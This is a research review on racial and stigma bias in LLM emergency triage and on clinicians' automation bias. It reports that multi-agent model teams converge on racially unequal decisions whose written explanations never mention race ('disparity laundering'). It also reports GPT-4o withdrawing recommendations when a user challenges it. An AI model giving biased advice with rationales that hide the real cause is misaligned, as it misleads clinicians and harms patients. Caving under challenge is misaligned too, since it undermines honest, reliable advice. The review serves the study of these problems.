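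### Teams of models that agree with each other

The fever case comes from an experiment on teams of models. Some developers have several copies of a language model, known as agents, discuss a case before answering, in the hope that this will correct individual agents' mistakes. Wang, Wang and Yang tested whether discussion also corrects bias.

Researchers took 120 emergency cases and wrote versions of each that differed only in the word for the patient's race. They tested five openly available models, including MedGemma, which Google tuned for medicine. In each run, five agents based on the same model answered separately, then read other agents' answers over two rounds and could revise their own. The model then combined the five answers into one decision.

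The researchers arranged the agents in four ways: each agent could read all the others, only its two neighbours in a ring, only the agent before it in a chain, or only a central agent that read everyone. With five models, this made 20 teams.

The bias was present before the agents discussed anything. The table compares the median first answer of the five agents on the Black and white versions of each case, over 1,440 comparisons per model.

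| Model | Black version more urgent | White version more urgent | Share of comparisons that differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 127 | 26 | 10.6% |
| MedGemma 27B | 93 | 24 | 8.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99 | 11 | 7.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 80 | 25 | 7.3% |
| Phi-4 | 63 | 26 | 6.2% |

In most comparisons, race made no difference to the triage level. When the levels differed, the models rated the Black version as more urgent two to nine times as often as the white version. Chance alone would not produce such one-sided results in all five models.

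After discussion, all 20 teams still gave the Black versions more urgent triage on average, by between 0.019 and 0.069 of a level. A gap of 0.05 equals moving one Black patient in 20 up by one level. The gap grew between the first answers and the final decision in 12 teams, shrank in seven and stayed the same in one. Most teams also rated Hispanic and Asian versions as more urgent than white ones.

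In the fever case, the two agents that had given the Black man a 3 changed their answers to 2 after receiving the other agents' answers. The team's final decision was a unanimous 2 for the Black man and a unanimous 3 for the white man. Each decision looks reasonable by itself, and no agent received both versions to compare. Wang and colleagues call this "disparity laundering" because an unequal decision ends up looking like a neutral consensus.

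The researchers repeated part of the experiment with Qwen3 and Mistral and required every agent to explain its reasons in writing. The final triage level differed between the Black and white versions in 62 of 720 pairs, but none of the agents' 1,983 explanations mentioned race. Some of these differences were probably random, in which case there was no racial reason to give. But the average gaps imply that most of the 62 favoured the Black version, as in the main experiment. A language model's explanation is further generated text and need not describe what produced the decision. A doctor who read only the explanation would have no reason to suspect that race had played a part.

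Comparing accuracy by race would not have revealed the problem. On the 60 cases with a triage level in the hospital's records, each model's average error differed by at most 0.034 of a level between the Black and white versions.

### Stigmatising details in the record

Counterfactual tests of race keep the rest of the notes the same, including any details that carry a stigma. In October 2026, UT Southwestern's *Artificial intelligence-enabled triage tools may reflect human biases* described a test of such details, which the emergency physician Philip Jarrett and colleagues published in *npj Digital Medicine*.

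The researchers took emergency records from Stanford and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston and paired patients who seemed about equally ill on arrival, only one of whom later deteriorated. They asked three open-source language models which patient in each pair was more likely to get worse and should have priority. With neutral clinical information, all three models chose the right patient well above half the time. The researchers then added a detail to the record of the patient who would deteriorate and checked whether the model switched to the other patient.

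This design measures harm more directly than changing a label does, because it shows when a detail leads a model to pass over a patient who later got worse. Alexander (2026), in *Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first*, reports results from 221,556 comparisons. Describing the patient as a frequent visitor to the emergency department made the models switch away from the sicker patient in up to 9.4% of comparisons, and a history of psychiatric emergencies did so in up to 9.5%. The effect of frequent visits appeared in every model and at both hospitals.

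Jarrett and colleagues also compared neutral and stigmatising wording. The stigmatising version caused more harmful switches in every case, by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. However, some paired phrases also differed in meaning. One pair contrasted a patient on maintenance treatment for opioid addiction with a patient who had injected heroin that day. The change in priority may therefore partly reflect a medical difference, not only the wording.

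Adding race, language or insurance status did not cause consistent harmful switches. This does not necessarily contradict the results of Wang and colleagues, because the two experiments looked for different things. Jarrett and colleagues counted cases in which a detail lowered the priority of the patient who deteriorated. If the word "Black" tends to raise a patient's priority, they would not have counted this as harmful.

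### What a changed answer proves

If a model's answers change consistently in one direction when only a label changes, the label caused the change. This is stronger evidence of cause than comparing real patients, who also differ in many other ways, but it doesn't show that the change was wrong.

Some differences in treatment are medically appropriate. A 30-year-old woman with abdominal pain may need a pregnancy test that a man with the same pain does not. A doctor might admit a patient with pneumonia because the patient is homeless and has nowhere to recover. *Auditing Sex/Gender Disparities* therefore counts a difference as bias only if the patients have the same clinical picture and the difference rests on a non-clinical characteristic. Wang and colleagues tested sex only on cases in which it should not affect care. It is harder to settle whether homelessness or race is clinically relevant,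 and someone with medical knowledge has to decide case by case. The two physicians who reviewed mental health recommendations for Omar and colleagues made this judgment for some of the study's cases.

The test also doesn't show which of the two answers is better. Doctors have often undertreated Black patients, but Wang and colleagues reject the view that triaging them more urgently is a welcome correction. Emergency departments have limited staff and beds, so moving one patient up the queue makes others wait longer, and unnecessary tests and admissions carry risks.

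White patients may also be the ones who lose out. Most of the models in the experiment rated patients as less urgent than hospital staff had. When Llama's agents could all read one another's answers, the team rated 53% of cases as less urgent than staff had and 12% as more urgent. A model that rates urgency too low, but slightly less often for Black patients, leaves a larger share of white patients waiting too long. However, the staff ratings used as the standard may themselves be biased.

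Omar and colleagues warn that extra mental health referrals can stigmatise patients and lead doctors to mistake a physical illness for a psychological one. The extra scans for high-income patients fit the more familiar pattern of richer people getting more care.

Counterfactual tests measure a model's answers, not patient outcomes, which also depend on how clinicians respond to the advice. The tests can also miss a bias that does not depend on the label they change. If staff wrote shorter notes about Black patients, a model might recommend worse care because the notes were short, and changing "Black" to "white" in a note would not change the recommendation.

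### Prompts that are meant to reduce bias

The simplest remedy is to tell the model to be fair. *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*, a systematic review, found that such prompts showed promise in some studies. The experiments on triage and mental health referrals were less encouraging.

Omar and colleagues challenged GPT-4o on 40 cases in which it had recommended a mental health assessment for a labelled patient but not for the unlabelled one. In 30 cases it openly justified the recommendation by the patient's group, and it withdrew 20 of these recommendations. It also withdrew four of the other ten, for a total of 24 reversals. Chatbots often back down when a user challenges them, and the researchers did not report challenging sound recommendations for comparison, so it is unclear how many reversals reflect better judgement. A doctor would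 also need to suspect bias before challenging the model, and most doctors see only one version of the patient.

Wang and colleagues tried several remedies on their 20 teams. They first instructed the model, at the final step, to use only clinical information and ignore race. This changed the gap by no more than about 0.02 of a level, and widened it in some teams. Removing the patient's race from the final step had just as little effect. The agents had already assigned different triage levels to the Black and white versions of a patient, and the final step combined those levels.

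The researchers then warned every agent about stereotypes before it answered and told it to make the same decision for otherwise identical patients from different groups. This widened the gap in 17 of the 20 teams. The average gap across the four arrangements rose from 0.033 to 0.078 of a level for Phi-4 and from 0.050 to 0.061 for Qwen3, which had the smallest increase. The reason is unclear from the experiment, but a warning about race may draw more attention to the word "Black" in the case.

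Changing what the agents read worked better. The researchers gave each of the five agents a different version of the patient: white, Black, Hispanic, Asian or with no race stated. When every agent could read all the others' answers, the gap between the agents given the Black and white versions was 67% to 94% smaller than the ordinary team's gap. In the chain, where each agent read only one other agent's answer, a gap remained in two models and widened in three. In every arrangement, the final step used the version with no race stated, so the team's decision could not depend on a racial label.

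Hiding the patient's race from every agent is a simpler way to guarantee a gap of zero, because it makes the two versions identical. Wang and colleagues found that this barely reduced accuracy. But it works only when race appears as a word that someone can delete. The details that Zhang tested would still be in the record, and deleting all of them would remove information that doctors need.

### Whether newer models do better

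Omar and colleagues tested nine models, all released in 2024 or earlier. Wang and colleagues tested models released between late 2024 and mid-2025, none of which is among the strongest available in late 2026. Neither team tested a commercial clinical product such as OpenEvidence.

Both experiments tested versions of Llama, Qwen and Phi, one generation apart. Omar and colleagues found that the models they tested, taken together, rated Black patients as slightly more urgent than unlabelled ones. The newer versions still rated Black patients as more urgent than white ones, so the update did not remove the effect. The two teams used different cases and measures, so their results cannot show whether the effect shrank.

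Better models may be less affected, but the evidence is weak. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, Phi-4 matched the hospital's triage levels most closely and changed its answers least often when the patient's race changed. Mistral was the least accurate and changed its answers most often. The other three models did not follow this pattern, and five models are too few to establish a trend. Jarrett advises testing each AI tool against real patients' outcomes before using it, because bias varies so much between models.

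## Why do clinicians accept wrong advice from a machine?

Hospitals that keep a "human in the loop" rely on clinicians to review a model's output and catch its errors before anyone acts on it. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) warns that people aren't always effective and consistent reviewers. Researchers have mostly tested clinicians with advice that is wrong regardless of the patient's race, sex or income, so the results show how clinicians respond to a machine's errors in general.

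### Errors of omission and commission

Researchers first described automation bias in aviation, where pilots fly with an autopilot and warning systems. They distinguish errors of omission, in which a person overlooks a problem because the system did not flag it, from errors of commission, in which a person acts on wrong output without checking it against other evidence. A pilot makes an omission error by missing a fuel leak because no warning light came on, and a commission error by shutting down a healthy engine because the computer wrongly reported a fire. Radiologists can likewise overlook a tumour that the software left unmarked, or call back a healthy woman because it marked a harmless shadow.

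Psychologists offer several explanations. Accepting an answer takes less effort than working one out. People also tend to think of computers as competent, objective and consistent, which gives a computer's advice authority. And when people share a task with a machine, they may feel less responsible for the result, much as people often work less hard in a group than alone.

Clinicians probably do not accept wrong advice from a machine mainly because they see machines as authoritative. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of research on AI and diagnosis, describes an experiment in which Gaube and colleagues gave physicians the same wrong advice, labeled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert. The physicians' accuracy suffered about equally under both labels, so what looks like deference to machines may partly be deference to advice in general.

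Clinicians check reliable systems the least because checking them rarely turns up an error. Suppose that software for reading scans is wrong in one case in 200, and that a proper check takes three minutes. A radiologist who checks every case spends ten hours for each error she catches, while other patients wait. If the software were wrong in one case in ten, she would catch an error every half hour and be reminded regularly why she was checking.

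Competing tasks make this complacency worse. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the experiments then available and found that complacency affected both experts and novices, and that simple practice did not cure it. They also concluded that automation bias affects both individuals and teams, and that training and instructions do not prevent it.

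### Radiologists given wrong suggestions

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a rating supposedly from a new AI system, which the researchers had in fact simulated. The first ten ratings were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

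| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups did about equally well when the suggestions were correct, but even the very experienced radiologists got fewer than half of the mammograms right when the suggestions were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists were the most likely to follow a suggestion that overstated how suspicious a mammogram was.

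These figures may overstate how much the wrong suggestions misled radiologists. Dratsch and colleagues compared mammograms that had correct suggestions with mammograms that had wrong ones, and included none without a suggestion, so some of the gap may be help from correct advice. Sánchez adds that a system that is wrong in 12 cases out of 40 is far worse than those in clinical use, and that no patient's care depended on the ratings. In practice radiologists would see fewer wrong suggestions, but it is unclear whether they would catch a larger or smaller share of them, since people check a reliable system less.

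Taib and colleagues tested omission errors in a 2026 eye-tracking experiment. Ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service read 60 examinations with and without AI. For the cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% without AI and 39% with it. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, they also looked at these cases less often and for less time when they had the AI. Taib and colleagues deliberately included many AI errors, so the experiment doesn't show how often this happens in screening either.

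A large trial in real care had more favourable results. Sweden's MASAI trial randomly assigned more than 105,000 women to ordinary screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI support. Sánchez reports that radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI, compared with 5.0 without it. Cancers found between screenings, which include those that radiologists had missed, were no more common with AI (1.55 per 1,000 women, compared with 1.76). On average, any automation bias in the trial did not outweigh the benefit of AI. However, a small group of women whose cancers the AI misses more often could still be harmed without this showing in the average.

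### Correct judgements that pathologists gave up

To isolate automation bias, researchers need to know what a clinician would have decided without the advice. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) recruited 28 pathology professionals, nearly all of them pathologists and more than half with over 15 years' experience. The participants estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Two weeks later, they repeated the task on the same images with help from a working AI model, which was accurate on about half of them.

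Laboratories need at least 25% tumour cells for one common kind of DNA sequencing, so Rosbach and colleagues counted an estimate as correct if it was on the same side of 25% as the true value. They recorded automation bias when a participant's first estimate was correct, the AI's was wrong, and the participant's second estimate was wrong too. This happened in 38 of 560 AI-aided estimates, or about 7%. In another 29 cases, correct advice led a participant to fix a mistake.

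The 7% is a share of all AI-aided estimates, including those where the AI was right and this error could not occur. The chance that a pathologist gives up a correct judgement when the AI contradicts it must therefore be higher than 7%. But nobody repeated the task without AI, and people who estimate the same image twice don't always give the same answer, so some of the 38 changes might have happened anyway. Rosbach and colleagues note that earlier studies in other specialties found rates of 6% to 11% with the same kind of measure.

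The AI's advice still made the estimates more accurate on average, even though it led more participants to cross the 25% line in the wrong direction than in the right one. Without a time limit, the average error fell from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7.

Most participants moved their estimates part of the way towards the AI's, an effect known as anchoring. Researchers measure this with the weight of advice, which is the change in a person's estimate divided by the distance between the first estimate and the advice. Suppose a pathologist first estimates 20%, sees an AI estimate of 40% and settles on 30%. She has moved 10 of a possible 20 points, so the weight is 0.5. If the true figure is 20%, her new estimate is also on the wrong side of the 25% threshold, and the laboratory may run a test that is unreliable on this sample.

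On a similar measure, the average in the experiment was 0.51. That can be reasonable, because averaging two independent and equally good estimates usually improves on both. But the participants also moved towards the AI's estimate when it was worse than their own, though by less, so they could partly recognise bad advice but could not disregard it.

### Trained physicians and flawed ChatGPT answers

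Language models give advice in sentences, and doctors usually choose whether to ask for it. In the summer of 2025, Qazi, Ali and colleagues ran a randomised trial of such advice in Pakistan, which they report in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the answers critically.

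Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six invented patients and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o along with ordinary reference sources. Half the physicians got the recommendations unchanged. For the other half, the researchers inserted serious errors in three of the six cases. Three physicians who did not know the group assignments scored the answers for the diagnoses considered, the evidence for and against them, and the next steps proposed.

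Physicians with unchanged recommendations scored 84.9% on average and those with flawed ones scored 73.3%, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. Their leading diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with unchanged recommendations and 76.1% with flawed ones. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants in each group chose to consult ChatGPT.

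The result fits Parasuraman and Manzey's conclusion that training does not prevent automation bias, but it can't confirm that conclusion because every participant had taken the course. Untrained physicians might have done even worse. The trial shows that flawed advice is worse than good advice, but it had no group that worked without ChatGPT, so it can't show how flawed advice compares with no advice.

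### Experience, confidence and time

Experience usually protects clinicians against wrong advice, but studies differ on how much. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery, on 20 brain scans with and without AI. When the AI reported an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers rated the scan as unremarkable in only 7 of 30 readings, compared with 19 of 30 when they worked alone. With the AI, the number fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers.

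Very experienced radiologists in the mammography experiment, by contrast, made many errors when the advice was wrong. The type of error may explain part of the difference. The aneurysm figures cover only false alarms, and experienced mammogram readers also resisted suggestions that were too high better than inexperienced readers did. With 30 readings at each level of experience, the aneurysm study may also have been too small to detect a modest effect among experts.

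In the pathology experiment, more experienced participants gave the AI's estimates less weight. So did those who had been more confident working alone, though this effect was small. But participants who felt more confident while using the AI relied on it more. It is unclear whether confidence led to reliance or the reverse, since people may feel surer of an answer when it matches the AI's. A doctor who has just accepted a wrong answer may therefore feel no doubt about it, so doctors can't count on doubt to alert them to a mistake.

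Rosbach and colleagues also put a ten-second countdown on half of the images. With the countdown, the weight participants gave the AI rose from 0.48 to 0.54. They gave up a correct judgement 19 times in each condition, but their average error in those cases was 27.8 percentage points with the countdown and 19.4 without it. That comparison rests on only 38 estimates. Outside pathology, Rice and colleagues found in 2008 that people depended more on automation when short of time, while Rieger and Manzey found in 2022 that they relied on it less. A countdown also doesn't fully reproduce the pressure in a hospital, which comes from the number of patients still waiting.

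These errors are typically associated with heavy workload, but people also make them when they have only one task. The difficulty of checking the advice may matter as much. A radiologist can check a marked spot on a mammogram by looking at it, but a physician checking a language model's diagnosis has to do much of the reasoning that the model was supposed to save. Sánchez suggests that this is why AI has helped doctors more with finding things in images than with open-ended diagnosis, though no trial has tested the idea.

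Fluent writing may also hide errors. NEJM Clinician calls mistakes that sound plausible a "fluency trap". The worry is reasonable, but all the recommendations in the Pakistan trial came from ChatGPT, so the trial did not compare fluent errors with the same errors in clumsier prose. Sánchez found no study that tested the effect of fluency directly.

### When clinicians reject good advice

Clinicians can also trust a machine too little. In *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, five radiology societies use the term "algorithmic aversion" for the tendency to reject information because it comes from an algorithm. In the pathology experiment, participants seldom crossed the 25% line because of the AI's advice, whether that advice was right or wrong. Rosbach and colleagues concluded that automation bias was not the main bias in their experiment.

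Rejecting good advice can make diagnoses much less accurate. In a trial that Goh and colleagues published in 2024, 50 American physicians diagnosed invented patients with ordinary reference sources, and half of them could also use GPT-4. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that chance could explain. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians may have written poor prompts or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, but the trial did not test either explanation.

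Newer models are much stronger than GPT-4, so ignoring their advice could do more harm. An essay in *JAMA*, reported by Medical Economics, argues that where AI consistently outperforms doctors, it also outperforms doctors working with AI, so adding a human reviewer can make care worse. But the argument concerns average performance and has little bearing on patients for whom a model is systematically wrong. A reviewer who overrode the model only for those patients would still improve care.

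Clinicians also miss good advice when it arrives among too many false alarms, a problem called alert fatigue. The Epic Sepsis Model shows how this can arise. Hundreds of US hospitals used it to warn staff of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Wong and colleagues checked the model against 38,455 hospital stays and reported in 2021 that only 12% of its alerts were correct, so staff would have to respond to about eight alerts to find one patient with sepsis. Ignoring one alert is usually harmless, but a nurse who gets used to ignoring them may miss a patient who has sepsis.

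The same model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases. Staff who had learned to ignore its alerts could still have made omission errors if they took the absence of an alert as reassurance. This is only a possibility, because Wong and colleagues measured the model's accuracy and not the staff's reactions.

### Why a high acceptance rate proves little

Hospitals can easily count how often clinicians follow a system's recommendations, but a high rate is not by itself a sign of automation bias, because the count includes both correct and wrong recommendations. In an invented example, software answers a yes-or-no question about 100 patients and is right about 90 of them. Two doctors each accept 90 of its answers. Dr Adams accepts the 90 correct answers, rejects the ten wrong ones and makes no mistakes. Dr Brown accepts all ten wrong answers and rejects ten correct ones, so she makes 20 mistakes.

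Many of those apparent acceptances may be cases where the doctor would have reached the same conclusion alone. To identify them, researchers need the doctor's judgement before seeing the advice, the advice itself, the final decision and the right answer. Rosbach and colleagues had all four. Hospital records usually contain only the advice and the decision, and the right answer may never become known, for example when nobody tested for an infection.

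Sánchez lists innocent reasons why clinicians might almost never override a system. The model may be accurate, the cases may be simple, or the system may issue alerts only when it is very likely to be right. A less innocent reason is that the workflow gives clinicians no opportunity to disagree. Frequent overrides are just as ambiguous, since they can reflect careful judgement or alert fatigue. In *Over-Relying on Reliance*, Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025) argue more broadly against evaluating clinical AI mainly by trust, reliance and acceptance, because these measures often fail to capture when AI is useful to clinicians and when it isn't.

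### Does long use weaken unaided skill?

A clinician needs independent skill to notice a machine's mistakes, and people can lose skills they stop practising. The main evidence that this happens with clinical AI is a 2025 study of colonoscopy by Budzyń and colleagues. During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Software can mark suspected adenomas on the screen as the camera moves. In an earlier trial with 685 patients, doctors using such software found at least one adenoma in 54.8% of patients, compared with 40.4% without it.

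Budzyń and colleagues studied how well 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres worked without AI after becoming used to it. In colonoscopies performed without AI, the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) in the three months before the centres introduced AI and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) in the three months after. The drop remained after adjustment for other recorded differences.

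If the doctors had become less skilled, patients examined without AI would now be worse off than before doctors started using it. But the study was not randomised, and Sánchez points out that seasonal changes, other trends over time or a different mix of patients could also explain the drop. For example, doctors could have begun using the software for patients they thought more likely to have adenomas, leaving lower-risk patients in the group examined without it.

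Even if AI caused the drop, the doctors may not have lost any ability. They might have searched less carefully because they expected a marker on the screen, or the centres might have changed how they organised work. Three months is also too short to show whether the drop lasts. Sánchez's search found no other study that directly measured clinicians' unaided performance after routine AI use.

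## What happens to clinicians' decisions when the advice is discriminatory?

Clinicians can rarely recognise discriminatory advice from a single case, because each recommendation may look reasonable on its own. A few experiments have tested whether people who receive such advice start to discriminate themselves. In the most direct one, on mental health emergencies, clinicians who received no advice treated Black and white men about the same, but those given instructions by a biased model called the police on Black men more often.

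### Police or medical help

Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, recruited 438 clinicians from hospitals in the United States and Canada and 516 people without clinical expertise. Each participant read eight summaries of calls to an invented crisis hotline, all about men in mental health emergencies, and decided whether to send medical help or the police in each case. The instructions said to call the police only if the man might turn violent. Either mistake is dangerous, since a violent man may hurt paramedics and police may hurt a man who is only ill.

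The researchers varied the man's race and religion at random, so the same summary described an African-American man to some participants and a white man to others. Some versions indicated that he was Muslim, and the rest did not mention religion.

One group of participants decided without advice. The other four groups saw advice from GPT-2, an early language model. The researchers tuned one version to recommend the police much more often for African-American and Muslim men, which took only 2,000 short example sentences. Another version recommended the police equally often regardless of race or religion. Each version gave either prescriptive or descriptive advice. Prescriptive advice recommended an action, for example "our model thinks you should call for police help". Descriptive advice flagged a risk of violence whenever the model would have recommended the police, but left the decision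 open.

Adam and colleagues report the results as odds ratios. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, and an odds ratio of 1 means that two groups have the same odds. An odds ratio of 1.54 for African-American men means that their odds of having the police called on them are 1.54 times those of white men. If clinicians called the police on 30% of white men, the odds would be 30 to 70, or 0.43. The odds for African-American men would then be 0.66, which is a rate of about 40%. If the rate for white men were 10%, the rate for African-American men would be about 15%.

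The table shows the clinicians' odds ratios for calling the police. The brackets give 95% confidence intervals, roughly the ranges of true values that fit the data.

| Advice | African-American men compared with white men | Muslim men compared with men whose religion was not mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.84 (0.60–1.17) | 0.85 (0.60–1.20) |
| Unbiased, prescriptive | 0.72 (0.50–1.04) | 0.98 (0.67–1.44) |
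| Biased, prescriptive | 1.54 (1.06–2.25) | 1.49 (1.01–2.21) |
| Unbiased, descriptive | 0.99 (0.69–1.41) | 1.01 (0.70–1.47) |
| Biased, descriptive | 1.12 (0.76–1.65) | 0.79 (0.53–1.18) |

Only biased prescriptive advice led to a statistically significant difference, and for Muslim men the interval barely excludes 1. People without clinical expertise reacted much like the clinicians, with odds ratios of 1.55 for African-American men and 1.72 for Muslim men. Clinicians may have had little relevant expertise because sending the police is not strictly a medical decision. Adam and colleagues compare the decision to restraining a patient or calling hospital guards.

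Clinicians' decisions can differ by race even if they respond to the advice in the same way for every patient. In a hypothetical example, a model recommends calling the police for 60% of Black men and 30% of white men. Clinicians call the police on 40% of the men for whom the model recommends it and on 20% of the others, whatever their race. They therefore call the police on 32% of Black men and 26% of white men, a gap of six percentage points, compared with 30 in the advice.

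By the same arithmetic, a two-point gap in the advice would lead to a gap of only 0.4 points in clinicians' decisions. Adam and colleagues deliberately made their model heavily biased. The triage models that Wang and colleagues tested changed their scores with race far less often, so advice from such models would probably change clinicians' decisions less.

### Flags and instructions

When the biased model recommended calling the police, clinicians' odds of doing so were 2.82 times as high (confidence interval 1.81–4.40) as when it recommended medical help. A flag from the same model had no detectable effect (odds ratio 0.87, confidence interval 0.57–1.33). The intervals don't overlap, which is good evidence that clinicians followed the biased model less when it only raised a flag.

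The evidence that flags prevent discrimination is weaker. The odds ratio for African-American men was 1.54 with instructions and 1.12 with flags, but the confidence intervals overlap so much that chance could explain the difference. For Muslim men, the odds ratio fell from 1.49 to 0.79, which is harder to attribute to chance. Adam and colleagues analysed each group of participants separately and concluded that flags let people keep their original, unbiased judgement.

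Clinicians did follow flags from the unbiased model, with an odds ratio of 1.57. Adam and colleagues suggest that clinicians responded differently to the two models because the biased one flagged more calls overall, and they may have found it unreasonable to call the police so often. If so, flags might offer less protection against a model that flagged more Black men and fewer white men but kept the total the same, because clinicians would have no excess of flags to make them suspicious.

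Flags also have a drawback, because clinicians followed the unbiased model less when it flagged calls (1.57) than when it gave instructions (2.74). Many clinical models already give a risk score, which Adam and colleagues compare to a flag because it does not recommend an action. But some organisations attach an action to each level of the score, which makes the score work more like an instruction.

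Clinicians appeared unbiased without advice, but the study may have missed some prejudice. The summaries stated the man's race outright, and one said he didn't drink because he was a practising Muslim. Adam and colleagues acknowledge that such direct statements may not trigger unconscious prejudice, and that a name, an accent or a photograph might have revealed more of it. This limitation matters less for the effect of the advice, because all five groups read the same kind of summary.

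### Explanations that did not expose the bias

Some regulators and researchers have suggested that a model should show how it reached a prediction so that clinicians can spot its mistakes. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. They recruited 457 physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who treated hospital patients in 13 US states. In an online survey, the clinicians read about patients with acute respiratory failure, when the lungs can't supply enough oxygen or remove enough carbon dioxide. For each patient, they judged the likelihood of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a long-term lung disease.

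The clinicians assessed two patients without AI and then six with a model's predictions. For three of the six, the predictions came from a standard model, and for the other three from a systematically biased one. The University of Michigan's *Human Algorithm Interactions for Acute Respiratory Failure Diagnosis*, the trial's registration, describes three versions of the biased model, and each clinician saw only one:

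- One always rated heart failure as very likely in patients with a body mass index of 30 or more, the usual definition of obesity.
- Another always rated pneumonia as very likely in patients aged 80 or over.
- The last always rated COPD as very likely when the researchers had applied a filter to the patient's X-ray.

All the clinicians saw the model's predictions, and half also saw explanations that highlighted the parts of the X-ray the model had supposedly used.

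| Help from the model | Clinicians' accuracy | Change from working alone, in percentage points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0% | |
| Standard predictions | 75.9% | +2.9 (+0.5 to +5.2) |
| Standard predictions with explanations | 77.4% | +4.4 (+2.0 to +6.9) |
| Biased predictions | 61.7% | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) |
| Biased predictions with explanations | 63.9% | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

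When the model's predictions were biased, showing clinicians explanations raised their accuracy by only 2.3 percentage points. The true effect could be anywhere from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, so a modest benefit is possible. Even with explanations, clinicians using the biased model were clearly less accurate than clinicians working alone.

Sarah Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the research team had expected clinicians to notice that the areas highlighted in the explanations had nothing to do with the illness, and to stop relying on the model. Michael Sjoding, one of the researchers, told Axios (*AI guardrails can fall short in health care*, 2023) that the explanation for the heart failure model highlighted body fat.

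It is unclear why they didn't. AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that 66.7% of participants did not know AI could be systematically biased by patient demographics. Someone who doesn't expect such bias may see a highlighted patch of fat as a minor oddity and still trust the prediction. The trial did not test whether telling clinicians about this bias beforehand would have helped.

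The biased predictions lowered clinicians' accuracy by about four times as much as the standard ones raised it. Suppose a hospital used a model that worked like the standard one for 80% of patients and like the biased one for the other 20%. Based on the figures for predictions shown without explanations, the gains and losses would almost cancel out, leaving average accuracy at about 73%. A hospital that checked only the average would not notice that clinicians' accuracy had fallen to about 62% for one patient in five.

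The trial's results show how clinicians respond to a model that is consistently wrong about certain cases, including those of older or heavier patients. None of the biases concerned race or sex, and the image filter was not a patient characteristic. Clinicians may be more alert to racial bias than to the biases tested, or they may miss it just as often.

The biased models also erred in only one way, by predicting disease too readily. The Hospitalist reports that most of the loss in accuracy came from lower specificity, meaning clinicians more often diagnosed diseases the patients didn't have. The trial provides less evidence about models that wrongly rate a group as healthy, as the chest X-ray models did for Black patients and patients on Medicaid.

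Clinicians who answer an online survey may also behave differently at work, and the participants were fairly young, with a median age of 34.

### Errors that continue after the advice stops

If people learn a model's bias, its effects may persist after the model is removed. Vicente and Matute (2023) tested this in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*. Their participants were psychology students and online volunteers, not clinicians, and the disease was invented.

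Participants looked at images of "tissue" made up of dark and light cells. Some learned that a sample with more dark cells than light ones was diseased, and others learned the opposite rule. A fictitious AI system then labelled each sample as positive or negative. Whichever rule participants had learned, the system mislabelled every sample with 40% dark cells and 60% light cells and labelled all the others correctly.

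In the first experiment, 169 students classified 60 samples, including ten that the system got wrong. Students with the system's advice made an average of 2.21 errors on those ten, compared with 0.69 for students without it. Two further experiments, with about 200 online volunteers each, tested what happened after the advice stopped. The table shows how often participants misclassified the kind of sample that the system got wrong.

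| Experiment and group | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|
| Second experiment, advice only in the first phase | 35% | 18% |
| Second experiment, no advice | 6% | 5% |
| Third experiment, advice only in the first phase | 37% | 33% |
| Third experiment, advice only in the second phase | 7% | 37% |

In the second experiment, errors halved when the advice stopped but remained more than three times as common as in the group that had never had it. In the third, errors barely fell. Practising without advice first gave no protection. Participants who had classified these samples almost perfectly on their own misclassified 37% of them once the system started giving advice.

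The bias also spread to samples the system had never given advice on. Both experiments included five samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which the rule could not classify. In the third experiment, participants who had already used the system classified an average of 3.72 of the five in the direction of its bias, compared with 2.65 for those who had not yet used it.

Many participants followed the system even though they knew it made mistakes. In the third experiment, 80.7% said they had noticed errors in its advice. People can know that a system is sometimes wrong without knowing which of its answers to reject.

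Vicente and Matute offer two explanations for the continuing errors. People who have been following advice may need time to start examining the samples closely again. Or they may have learned a new rule from the system, such as that a sample with slightly more light cells is diseased. The researchers think the second explanation fits better, because errors remained common throughout the second phase of the third experiment and the bias spread to the ambiguous samples.

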